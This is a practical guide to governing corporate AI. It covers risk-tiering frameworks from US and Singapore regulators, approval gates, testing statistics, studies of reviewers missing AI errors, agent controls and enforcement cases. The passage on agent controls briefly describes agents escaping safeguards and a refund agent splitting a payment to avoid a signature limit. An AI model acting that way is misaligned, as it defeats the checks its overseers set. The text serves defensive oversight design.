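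A company's tiers also differ from the AI Act's classes. The refund agent is outside the Act's high-risk class, but it belongs in the company's top tier because it can pay the wrong people. It makes sense to also put every use the Act classes as high-risk in the top tier, because the deployer's legal duties already require about that much work.

The company has to decide whether to score a use's risk before or after counting the controls. At the boiler maker, a person signs every refund above €200. If the reviewers count that signature, the agent looks fairly low-risk, but the signature helps only if the person reads what they sign. It is safer to score the use first as if nobody checked its output, and to base the depth of review on that score, which risk managers call inherent risk. The reviewers can then separately record the risk that remains after the checks, called residual risk.

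### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The document uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean what US law already called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term follows Executive Order 14434, published in October, and applies whether or not a system outperforms people.

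The framework creates no duties for banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They will probably do so anyway, because banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, so it partly fills the gap that the agencies left in April.

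The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Human oversight controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
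| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
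| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The risk pillar affects all the others, since examiners adjust their work to the stakes of each use. The OCC suggests that banks classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. Transfer of agency is roughly how much deciding and acting the bank has handed over to the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

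That example shows a gap in many inventories. Such an agent is not a model under the April guidance, and a bank that defines AI by technique may also leave it out of its AI inventory, in which case nobody would score its risk.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a more detailed list of factors that a bank might consider: the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions and interdependencies with other systems. Reversibility, which is easy to forget, distinguishes a bad draft that an employee can delete from a transfer that a bank may never recover once the recipient has moved the money on.

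The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it. A person "on the loop" watches the system and must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A clerk can approve each payment when there are 20 a day, but can only watch when there are 20,000. If payments settle within seconds, the clerk can stop later payments but not those that have already settled.

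When human oversight counts toward a system's risk classification, a bank can move a payment agent down a tier by adding an approval button, even if the reviewer has no time to assess each payment. An examiner who sees a low-risk classification therefore needs to know how often reviewers withhold approval.

The framework ends with a tiering method and tier definitions. The OCC labels both illustrative, so a bank that already has its own tiers has little reason to replace them. An examiner cannot object merely because a bank's scheme differs from the OCC's, but can ask why the bank put a payment agent in its lowest tier.

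### The state supervisors' playbook

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella body for state regulators, had released an AI framework for state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) says the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) adds that it covers generative AI, for which federal regulators then had no model-specific guidance.

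State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, Pape reports. That is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and the OCC oversees the large national ones. CSBS also wrote the playbook for examinations of state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, according to its press release on Targeted News Service. A mortgage company without a bank charter may now have to answer the same questions about its AI as a bank does, which is roughly what the Consumer Bankers Association had wanted.

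Published questions probably help small banks most. A bank with two compliance officers that gets most of its AI in vendor software can do more with a list of questions than with sixteen components and a lexicon. But a bank that knows which documents the examiner may request can also prepare them and leave every use in its existing tier. An examiner could guard against this by asking for an example of a use that moved to a higher tier after review, and what the bank then did differently. The 2011 guidance suggested a similar test for model validators.

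### Singapore's materiality assessment

The final guidelines of October 2026 from MAS, Singapore's central bank, address financial firms directly, as well as the bank's own examiners. They set supervisory expectations that firms may adapt to their own risks.

In the November 2025 draft, MAS asked firms to assess the "risk materiality" of each AI use. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's analysis of that draft, lists three factors:

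- **impact**, the consequences of a failure for the firm, its customers and other stakeholders;
- **complexity**, which depends on the technology, its application and the data;
- **reliance**, which covers the system's autonomy and the human oversight of the process that it supports.

A use's risk tier determines how much the firm has to explain about the system, how thoroughly it tests the system and how strictly it controls third-party AI. A firm that has not built AI into its business processes may need only basic policies. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the final guidelines, firms are also accountable for AI that outsiders develop or run for them. A bank therefore cannot assign a use to a lower tier just because a vendor operates the system.

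The MAS draft explicitly includes harm to customers and others in its assessment of risk. A lender that followed it would therefore have to consider the harm to wrongly refused applicants when rating the risk of its credit model. The US agencies' definition of model risk is purely financial and does not require this.

The MAS draft counts complexity when setting a system's risk tier, and the OCC framework does not. The OCC's approach seems better for this purpose, because complexity makes an error more likely to go unnoticed but not more harmful. An elaborate system that suggests titles for slides is still harmless. MAS has a good reason to consider complexity, since complex systems are harder to test and their failures are harder to foresee. But complexity can instead influence which tests reviewers choose, and the OCC's list of factors does include explainability and interdependencies.

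The guidelines take effect in two stages, Digital Policy Alert reports, and this could tempt firms to lower their materiality ratings before the second. MAS's draft put the materiality assessment with the inventory in the part on risk management, so firms will probably have to sort their uses by October 2027, a year before the related controls take effect. Rating a use as highly material would create little work for a firm in 2027 but much more from late 2028. Internal auditors should look closely at any use whose rating drops between those dates.

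### Sums, matrices and overrides

Suppose a company scores each use from 1 to 5 on five factors, and compares a payment agent with a drafting tool. The agent follows fixed rules and makes a few large supplier payments a day. Hundreds of employees use the drafting tool, which runs on a powerful language model but cannot send anything.

| Factor | Payment agent | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 5 | 2 |
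| Autonomy | 5 | 1 |
| Complexity | 1 | 5 |
| Scale | 1 | 4 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **15** |

**A sum** ranks the drafting tool above the agent. If the company calls totals of 5 to 11 low, 12 to 18 medium and 19 to 25 high, both uses are medium, with the tool closer to the top. Adding the scores lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another, but the agent's simplicity doesn't reduce the loss if the company sends €40,000 to a fraudster.

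Companies add up scores to sort AI uses by risk. RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Tiering* (2026), a blog post by a seller of risk templates, recommends scoring six factors and assigning the tier by the composite score. It gives the top score for decision impact to models that directly determine credit decisions. If each factor were scored from 1 to 4, a model that alone decided who got a loan, but scored 1 on the other five factors, would total 9 of 24 points.

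Giving consequence and autonomy more weight helps less than one might expect, because the company would have to keep raising the weights as new uses arrived. If each counts *w* times as much as the other factors, the agent scores 10*w* + 3 and the drafting tool 3*w* + 12, so the agent ranks higher once *w* is above 9/7, or about 1.3. But a use that scores 3 on both consequence and autonomy and 5 on every other factor gets 6*w* + 15, and the agent ranks above it only if *w* is above 3.

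For decades before they used AI, car makers ranked possible faults by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A dangerous fault that was rare and easy to detect could score 40 (10 × 2 × 2) and rank below a common rattle that scored 90 (3 × 6 × 5). In 2019 the American and German industry bodies replaced the multiplication with a table that considers severity first.

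**A matrix** works in much the same way as that table. The company looks up the tier from two scores and ignores the rest:

| | Autonomy 1–2 | Autonomy 3 | Autonomy 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consequence 1–2** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Consequence 3** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Consequence 4–5** | Medium | High | High |

The payment agent now rates as high risk and the drafting tool as low risk. Managers can quickly see why, which helps when they dispute a rating. However, the drafting tool would still rate as low risk if the personnel department fed it medical records, because the matrix doesn't account for data sensitivity.

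**An override** keeps the sum but adds a rule that can only raise the tier. For example, any use that scores at least 4 on both consequence and autonomy could be rated high, whatever its total. The payment agent would then be high, and the drafting tool, with 15 points, would stay medium. The company can add other overrides for sensitive data or for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

The top tier needs to stay small. If a 5 on any of the five factors put a use in the top tier, the drafting tool would be there for its complexity alone. If scores were spread evenly and independently, about two thirds of all uses would have at least one 5. Real scores are not spread like that, but the top tier would still fill up quickly.

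For most companies, an override on consequence and autonomy is probably the best of the three rules, because it flags the payment agent as high risk without discarding the other information. Where real figures exist, they are better than points. Suppose the agent makes 500 payments a year, averaging €40,000, and sends one to the wrong account, and the company never recovers the money. The drafting tool produces 50,000 texts a year, and 1 per cent contain an error that costs €20 to correct. The expected annual losses are €40,000 for the agent and €10,000 for the drafting tool, whereas adding up the points ranked the drafting tool as the greater risk.

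### A drug maker's side-effect reports

Suppose a drug maker receives 50,000 reports of possible side effects a year, 5,000 of them serious. In the European Union, it generally has 15 days to pass on a serious report and 90 days for a non-serious one. A language model reads each report as it arrives and assigns it to a fast or slow queue. The governance function scores this use 5 for consequence, 4 for autonomy, 4 for complexity, 3 for scale and 5 for data sensitivity. The total of 21 makes the use high-risk under all three rules.

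The autonomy score of 4 is right because the model decides when somebody reads each report. The head of drug safety argues for a 2, which would move the use down to medium under the matrix, because employees read every report in the end. But if the drug is causing liver failure, waiting two months to read a report may account for all the harm.

Adding a reviewer for the slow queue may not justify a lower risk score either. If the model misses 2 per cent of the serious reports, 100 of them end up among 45,000 harmless ones, or about one in 450. People are bad at spotting something that rare. Before lowering the score, the drug maker could add known serious reports to the queue and measure how many the reviewer catches.

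It could also change the use. A serious report that the model misses would wait only slightly longer than it would have without the model if employees read all reports within a week, in order of arrival, and the model could only move a report forward. An autonomy score of about 2 would then be accurate, and the lower tier would be justified. The FDA's draft method also lets a company reduce risk by giving a model less influence on the decision.

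### Two uses of a factory camera

The boiler maker's inspection cameras check casings for scratches and dents. They score 4 for autonomy because they reject casings without human approval, and 2 for data sensitivity because the time of a scratch can reveal which shift caused it. They also score 2 for consequence, 3 for complexity and 4 for scale. The total is 15, and the use is medium risk under all three rules.

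An engineer then trains the same kind of camera to check gas-tight welds. Only the consequence score changes, from 2 to 5, which raises the total to 18. Weld inspection is still medium risk under the sum, the same tier as scratch inspection, although a bad weld could kill a family. The matrix and the override both put it in the top tier.

Every boiler also goes through a pressure test before it leaves the factory, which would find most leaks the camera missed, so the reviewers can reasonably record a low residual risk. Two years later the camera has an excellent record, and the production manager proposes testing only one boiler in ten to save four minutes on each boiler skipped. The camera, its software and its inventory entry haven't changed, but the company now relies on the camera far more, which raises the residual risk. MAS's term "reliance" fits this case better than "autonomy". The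 production manager may not think of the change as an AI matter, so the pressure test procedure should state that the camera's approval depends on every boiler being tested.

### Owners who score their own projects

The head of customer service knows more about the refund agent than anyone in the governance function. She also wants it live by spring, and a medium rating would let it skip the 80-hour review. She can reach medium without lying. She gives consequence a 3 because each refund is small, and autonomy a 3 because a person signs the larger ones.

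US regulators now favour lighter supervision of low-risk uses. This policy is sensible if the risk scores are right, but it gives owners one more reason to score their uses too low.

Totals that cluster just below a threshold are a sign of the problem. Suppose medium risk starts at 12 points, and 14 uses have exactly 11 points while only three have 12. If a use near the line were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that lopsided in favour of 11 would occur by chance less than once in 150 times. The pattern is a reason to reread those 14 entries, but it isn't proof, because lower totals may be more common anyway. Forms that owners submitted twice with one answer changed are worth rereading too.

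The simplest remedy is to ask owners for facts and have someone else turn them into scores. Owners can negotiate over how autonomous an agent is on a scale of 1 to 5, but if they are asked how much money it can send in a day before a person has to act, IT can check their answer in the payment system. For the refund agent, the answer might be €30,000, which would make a score of 3 hard to justify.

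The scorers need definitions too. RiskTemplate gives its top score to models that directly determine credit decisions, which is a good definition because two people will usually agree on whether a model does that. The governance function can test its definitions by having two reviewers score the same 20 uses separately. If they put six of the uses in different tiers, the wording is too vague, and owners will be able to argue for whichever result they prefer.

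### Too many uses in the low tier

Most uses of AI in an ordinary company are low-risk (100 of 120 at the boiler maker), so a full low tier doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. It becomes suspicious when incidents keep coming from it, or when a whole department, such as personnel, has no uses in any other tier.

A tier can also be too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) calls this under-classification and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. For a time, markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as equally safe, from the bonds of solid companies to complicated securities built from risky mortgage debt. The rating did not show how differently these investments would behave under stress.

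Risk can also build up across low-tier uses that share a model. Suppose a company has 40 such uses running on one vendor's language model and, because each is minor, spends no more than an hour reviewing any of them. If the vendor updates the model, the summaries, translations and form-fillers could all start leaving out numbers in the same week. The OCC lists interdependencies as one of the factors a bank might consider for a single use, but it does not require banks to add up their AI risk across uses. A company can make a rough assessment of its combined risk by sorting its inventory by underlying model. If one model supports dozens of low-tier uses, the company should treat the model itself as a medium or high risk.

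The governance function can look for individual sorting mistakes by searching the low tier for every use that can send a message outside the company, move money or affect somebody's job, loan or health. At the boiler maker, that search might return eight entries, which a reviewer can reread in a day. The search only works if the inventory records permissions accurately.

After a year, the company can also compare the tiers with what went wrong. High-tier uses may cause fewer incidents because they have more controls, so counting incidents is not enough. It also helps to ask how bad each incident could have been and whether the original score reflected that risk. If the worst near-miss of the year came from a use with 7 points, the company should find out which factor the scorers got wrong or which one was missing from the form.

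### Uses that change after scoring

A tier describes a use as it was when someone scored it. The drafting tool scores 1 for autonomy because it cannot send anything. If an update adds a "send" button and an employee sets the tool to answer routine emails overnight, its autonomy score should rise to 4 or 5, but the inventory will still list it as 1.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework envisages that a bank may reassess a use when a material change occurs. "Material" leaves a lot to the owner's judgement, and an owner who has to decide whether a change is material will often find that it is not. The boiler maker could instead list changes that always reopen the score:

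- the system gets a new permission or a higher limit;
- it starts to read a new kind of data;
- it affects a new group of people or operates in a new country;
- its volume doubles;
- the vendor replaces the underlying model;
- the company removes or weakens another check that the score or the approval assumed.

The list will cause some unnecessary rescoring, but redoing five scores takes a few minutes. A full review is needed only if the tier changes.

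The reviewers should also record the assumptions behind the score. "Low, provided that a person sends every message and the tool has no access to customer accounts" is more useful than "low", because an auditor can check both conditions two years later. IT can enforce some of these conditions. If the tool's credentials do not allow it to send email, anyone who wants to add that function must request new credentials, and that request can trigger a rescoring.

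Credentials do not show whether a human check still works. Suppose a clerk has to sign off on an agent's refunds above €200. The clerk rejected one in 30 in the first month but has rejected none of the last 600, spending about four seconds on each. The agent may have improved, but it is more likely that the clerk has stopped reading. Until somebody tests which explanation is right, the company should treat the agent as if it paid those refunds by itself.

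## Approving, testing and monitoring a use

The boiler maker's refund agent is in the top tier, so it gets an 80-hour review and needs the committee's approval. It also has to pass other gates, where a named person can stop the project or send it back. Suppose the company receives 10,000 warranty claims a month and the head of customer service wants the agent to settle most of them.

| Gate | Who decides | What should stop the project or send it back |
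|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Head of customer service, as owner | She doesn't know how often staff get the same claims wrong today |
| Assessment | Head of the AI governance function | The agent needs access that IT cannot restrict |
| Testing | Head of the AI governance function, on the testers' report | More errors than the agreed limit, or a single dangerous one |
| Approval | Committee | A serious fault without a fix, or nobody on call who can stop the agent |
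| Pilot | Head of customer service | The agent does worse than staff on the same claims |
| Release | Head of the AI governance function | The pilot missed one of the committee's conditions |
| Monitoring | Head of customer service; the manager on duty can stop the agent | Errors or daily payments above the alarm level |
| Change review | Head of the AI governance function; the committee if limits rise | The new version fails claims that the old one got right |
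| Shutdown | Head of customer service or the committee | Repeated incidents, or no tested version that the vendor still supports |

The company should write down the stopping conditions before anyone sees a result. By the time of the pilot, it has paid the vendor and announced a launch date, so it may accept an error rate that would have led it to end the project earlier.

It also needs to know how well its staff do the job now. Two experienced employees could each decide 500 old claims again without seeing the original decisions. If they find that staff paid the wrong amount in 1.5 per cent of cases, the company can require the agent's error rate to be no higher than that.

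For the assessment, *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends a written statement of what the agent is for. The statement covers the agent's users, the data it may use, the decisions it influences, the actions it must never take, and when it must hand over to a person. The refund agent's statement could forbid it to change a customer's bank details and require it to pass any mention of a gas smell to a person immediately.

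Most of the people who wrote the framework work for AstraZeneca, the clinical research company IQVIA or the chip maker NVIDIA. They drew on 113 documents and 18 interviews and applied the framework to four uses, such as choosing hospitals for a trial. They have not shown that it prevents errors, and they call for research on whether different assessors using it would reach the same result.

### What a clean test supports

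If the testers give the agent 300 old claims and it gets all of them right, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's true error rate is below about 1 per cent. An agent with an error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of getting 300 independent claims right, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The true rate could still be just under 1 per cent, which would mean nearly 100 errors a month if the agent handles 10,000 claims a month.

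| Cases tested | Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Possible errors per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |

The bound holds only if the test claims resemble the ones the agent will receive. If all 300 came from one week in which a faulty valve broke, they provide little evidence of how the agent handles claims for other repairs.

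Rare cases need a separate test. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 will contain about six fraudulent ones. An agent that catches all six could still miss up to 39 per cent of fraudulent claims, or nearly 80 a month. The testers should therefore collect separate samples of fraudulent claims and of messages that mention gas, because missing even one of those messages is unacceptable.

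Reusing the test claims also weakens the result. If the vendor corrects the agent's mistakes and the testers run the same 300 claims again, a clean result may show only that the agent now handles those claims correctly. The company should set aside some claims that neither the vendor nor the project team has seen.

An agent can also reach a correct answer through a faulty step. The refund agent might pay the right €120 because it copied the amount from the customer's email instead of checking the price list. If the next customer wrote €190, the agent might pay that too. Burugupalli and colleagues want companies to test an agent's steps as well as its final output. In their example, one part of a system correctly reads a trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves the hospitals' past recruitment, but the hand-off between them omits the hospitals' current capacity, so the ranking is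 misleading.

### Repeated tests and model updates

A language model can give different answers to the same claim. If the agent mishandles a particular claim one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90 per cent of the time, and ten runs will still miss it 35 per cent of the time. But running 30 claims ten times each can't replace testing 300 different claims, because it shows only how consistently the agent handles those 30.

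When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the testers have to repeat their tests, and the average score can hide what changed. For example, both versions might get six of 600 test claims wrong, but all six errors might now come from customers with two boilers. The testers will notice this only if they compare the versions claim by claim. They need to make the same comparison after the company rewrites the agent's instructions or changes the warranty terms it reads.

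Vendors don't always announce updates, so the boiler maker can run the same 50 claims every night and investigate if the answers change. This takes little effort, but a test of 50 claims will detect only fairly large changes.

### Pilot, release and monitoring

In the first month of the pilot, the agent could work on real claims but not pay anything. Staff would decide the same claims without seeing its answers, because otherwise they might just agree with it. In the second month, it could settle one claim in 20, only during office hours and up to €50. If both months met the committee's conditions, the head of the AI governance function would release the agent with its full limits.

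Complaints are a poor way to monitor an AI system that decides claims once it is in use. Customers may complain when it wrongly refuses a claim, but they rarely will when it overpays. The company should have staff recheck a random sample of claims, including refusals, at a rate of, say, 200 a month. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the sample will contain two errors on average, and six or more only about once in five years. If the rate rises to 4 per cent, it will contain at least six in about four months out of five. Six errors in a month is therefore a reasonable alarm level. A limit on daily payments is better protection against a fault that lasts only a weekend, which the sample will probably miss.

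### How well people catch errors

The committee could also require a person to check the agent's decisions before they take effect. How well this works depends on how many errors the person catches, and in recent experiments people missed many of them.

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including deliberate errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures, such as those with confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong cell of a table. When spotting an error required understanding the rules, they caught only 31 per cent.

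A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. Participants rejected fewer wrong figures if they had to type in the right ones, so a company should make it as easy to refuse an agent's proposal as to accept it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The time participants spent had almost no relation to their accuracy, so a reviewer who spends a minute on each refund may still not be catching many errors.

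Specialists also miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

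Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training on AI. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may still have helped.

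How well people correct an AI's error can also depend on the error's direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that it came from either a person or an AI. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers from Greece, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the right one if they believed an AI had given it. When the mark was too generous, the label made no measurable difference. If loan officers behave in the same way, they will be worst at correcting an AI that is too strict, which will hurt the applicants it wrongly refuses.

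These experiments may overstate the problem, because participants had less to lose than an employee who approves a bad payment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the empirical work consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. But the experiments may also understate the problem, because errors were far more common in them than they should be in a live system. A specialist interviewed in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* argues that people stop paying attention when they check something every day and never find anything wrong. A company therefore has no good reason to assume that its own reviewers do better.

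Reviewers can also make good work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments in which newer models produced better work on their own, but the quality of what professionals produced with them stayed flat.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate is better than guessing it. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs validation like any other part of the workflow. The boiler maker could plant 50 wrong refunds among the real ones over several weeks and block them in the payment system so that none is paid. If the reviewer catches 40, the true catch rate is probably between 66 and 90 per cent. At that rate, if the agent makes 100 errors a month, the reviewer would miss between 10 and 34 of them.

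There is less agreement on how to improve the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving people accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly, and reports that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by having software check whatever it can, such as whether a refund matches the price list, and leaving only questions of judgement to people.

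### Whether there are enough reviewers

Some companies approve a human check without working out who will do it. Suppose a bank's AI flags 2,000 suspicious payments a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. That is 100 hours of work a day. If each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing payments, the bank needs 17 people on duty, and more employees than that to cover holidays and weekends.

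If the bank has only five reviewers, each alert gets 54 seconds. The reviewers will probably approve most alerts after a glance, or a backlog will build up while customers wait for their money. The bank could hire more people, have the system flag fewer payments and accept that it will miss some fraud, or send only the largest payments to a person. Any of these is more honest than recording "human review" as a control when staff have no time to do it. The committee should ask for this calculation before it approves the use, and again when volumes grow.

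### Controls on agents

A reviewer who reads an agent's output after it has acted may be too late. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of an error and who can intervene. Reuters reports that some US banks have been tightening controls on their own agents to keep them from escaping safeguards (*Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026).

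**Permissions** should be as narrow as the work allows. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its "effective autonomy", meaning what it could plausibly do with its tools, credentials and connections if a control failed or an attacker took it over. The refund agent is supposed to read only warranty claims, but if its login also opens the whole customer database, the reviewers should assess it as having access to all of it.

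The limits should also be enforced outside the model. An instruction not to pay more than €200 is weak, because the model may misread it or a customer may talk it into an exception. A payment system that rejects larger amounts is much harder to get around. Even then, the wording of the limit matters. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent can take unexpected actions in pursuit of its goal, and that the problems can compound while it keeps acting. If the limit applied to each refund, the refund agent could settle a €350 claim with two refunds of €175, neither of which needs a signature. A limit per claim would prevent this.

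**Logs** should record the claim, the records the agent read, the model version, the tools it used, the amount, and who approved it, so that somebody can reconstruct each action. The agent must not be able to edit the logs. They are also the only practical way to find every customer affected by a fault.

**Approval before irreversible actions** lets reviewers focus on the actions where their review matters most. The agent can order parts alone because staff can still cancel the order. The company could also hold all refunds until the next working day. Staff would then have a few hours to cancel them, but customers would have a short wait.

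**A tested stop** requires more than pausing the agent in the vendor's software, which may keep it from reading new claims while payments already in the queue go out. The company should also be able to cancel the agent's credentials in its own payment system. The AI governance function can test this by calling the duty manager on a Saturday, asking for a stop, and timing how long it takes until the last payment. If the agent works around the clock and stopping it takes six hours, it will settle about 80 more claims in the meantime.

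Many banks seem to have no such stop. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, describes a Wolters Kluwer study in which 72 per cent of banks lacked "kill switches" for AI models and failure reporting. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software, so it benefits from such a result, but the result fits with what IT auditors and security staff told ISACA about their own employers.

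### Responding to an incident

If a vendor update changes how the agent reads dates and it starts refusing valid claims on a Saturday, the duty manager should be able to stop the agent without first proving what went wrong. Managers who need a committee's permission, or expect blame for a false alarm, will leave it running until Monday.

IT then saves the logs and notes which version was running, before the vendor changes anything else. Customer service searches for every claim with the same fault, including those of customers who never complained, starting with households without heating. Meanwhile, the lawyers check whom the company must inform. If personal data leaked, for example, EU law generally gives the company 72 hours after it learns of the breach to notify the data protection authority.

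Once the company has fixed the dates, the agent must pass the testing gate again before it restarts, and the testers add the failed claims to their permanent test set. The company should also find out why the nightly test missed the change. It should record near misses in the same way, since one wrong refund of €150 that a clerk catches by chance can reveal the same fault as 400 that go unnoticed.

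### Three cases and the gates that failed

Outsiders (a state attorney general, a trade union and a drug inspector) played a decisive part in exposing each of the following cases. Failures that a company's internal checks catch rarely become public, so the cases show how these checks fail but not how often.

**Earnest Operations** is an American student lender that used AI models to help decide who got a loan and at what price. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations under consumer protection and fair-lending law, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations.

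According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest did not follow its own approval process. Its policy required its compliance officer to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending rules, but the officer never received one. The office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Until September 2017, one model scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate for their college, which was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

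Earnest's testing and approval both failed. Comparing the model's results with and without the college default rate could have revealed the problem, and a technical block on criteria without a certificate would have forced someone to ask for that test. Human review made matters worse. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model without a written procedure or a record of their reasons, and the office alleged that Earnest later designed another model at least partly to replicate the earlier lending decisions. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year and after certain events, which may include a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.

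**Commonwealth Bank of Australia** announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, staff saw calls increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

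In August the bank reversed the decision, saying that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (quoted in Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Both claims about the calls could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer.

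The failure was in monitoring. The bank drew a conclusion about staffing that its figures did not support. The published accounts don't suggest that the bot malfunctioned. Before cutting the jobs, the bank could have tracked total calls, waiting times and overtime for several months. Experienced staff are also the fallback if a bot has to be switched off, so a plan to remove them should go through change review even if the software stays the same.

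Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. The company had also sold its drugs without process validation, which is proof that a manufacturing process reliably gives a good product. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent, in the letter's words, "never told you it was required".

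This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE considers the letter's separate section on inappropriate use of AI unprecedented in FDA enforcement.

Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit, which should have approved the agents' documents, had not reviewed batch records either. A reviewer who checked only the agents' documents could have corrected mistakes in the procedures and still overlooked the missing validation, because the agents had written nothing about it. The reviewer would have needed to know the rules independently of the AI to notice the omission.

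## Checking vendors and writing the contract

The boiler maker trained one of its five AI systems and bought the other four, but customers and regulators will hold it responsible for all of them. If the refund agent refuses valid claims, a household without heating will complain to the boiler maker rather than to the software company. Yet the boiler maker cannot control updates to the models it bought, or inspect their training data or weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Access to the weights would not help much anyway, because nobody can tell from them whether an agent handles warranty claims properly.

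Vendor due diligence, the checks a company makes on a supplier before and during a contract, relies on the vendor's documents, tests from the outside and contractual promises. The company usually sends a questionnaire, requests evidence, runs its own tests, negotiates the contract, monitors the vendor and eventually ends the relationship. It should agree exit terms before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

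### The supply chain

At least three other companies have a part in the boiler maker's chatbot:

| Company | What it controls | Boiler maker's contract with it |
|---|---|---|
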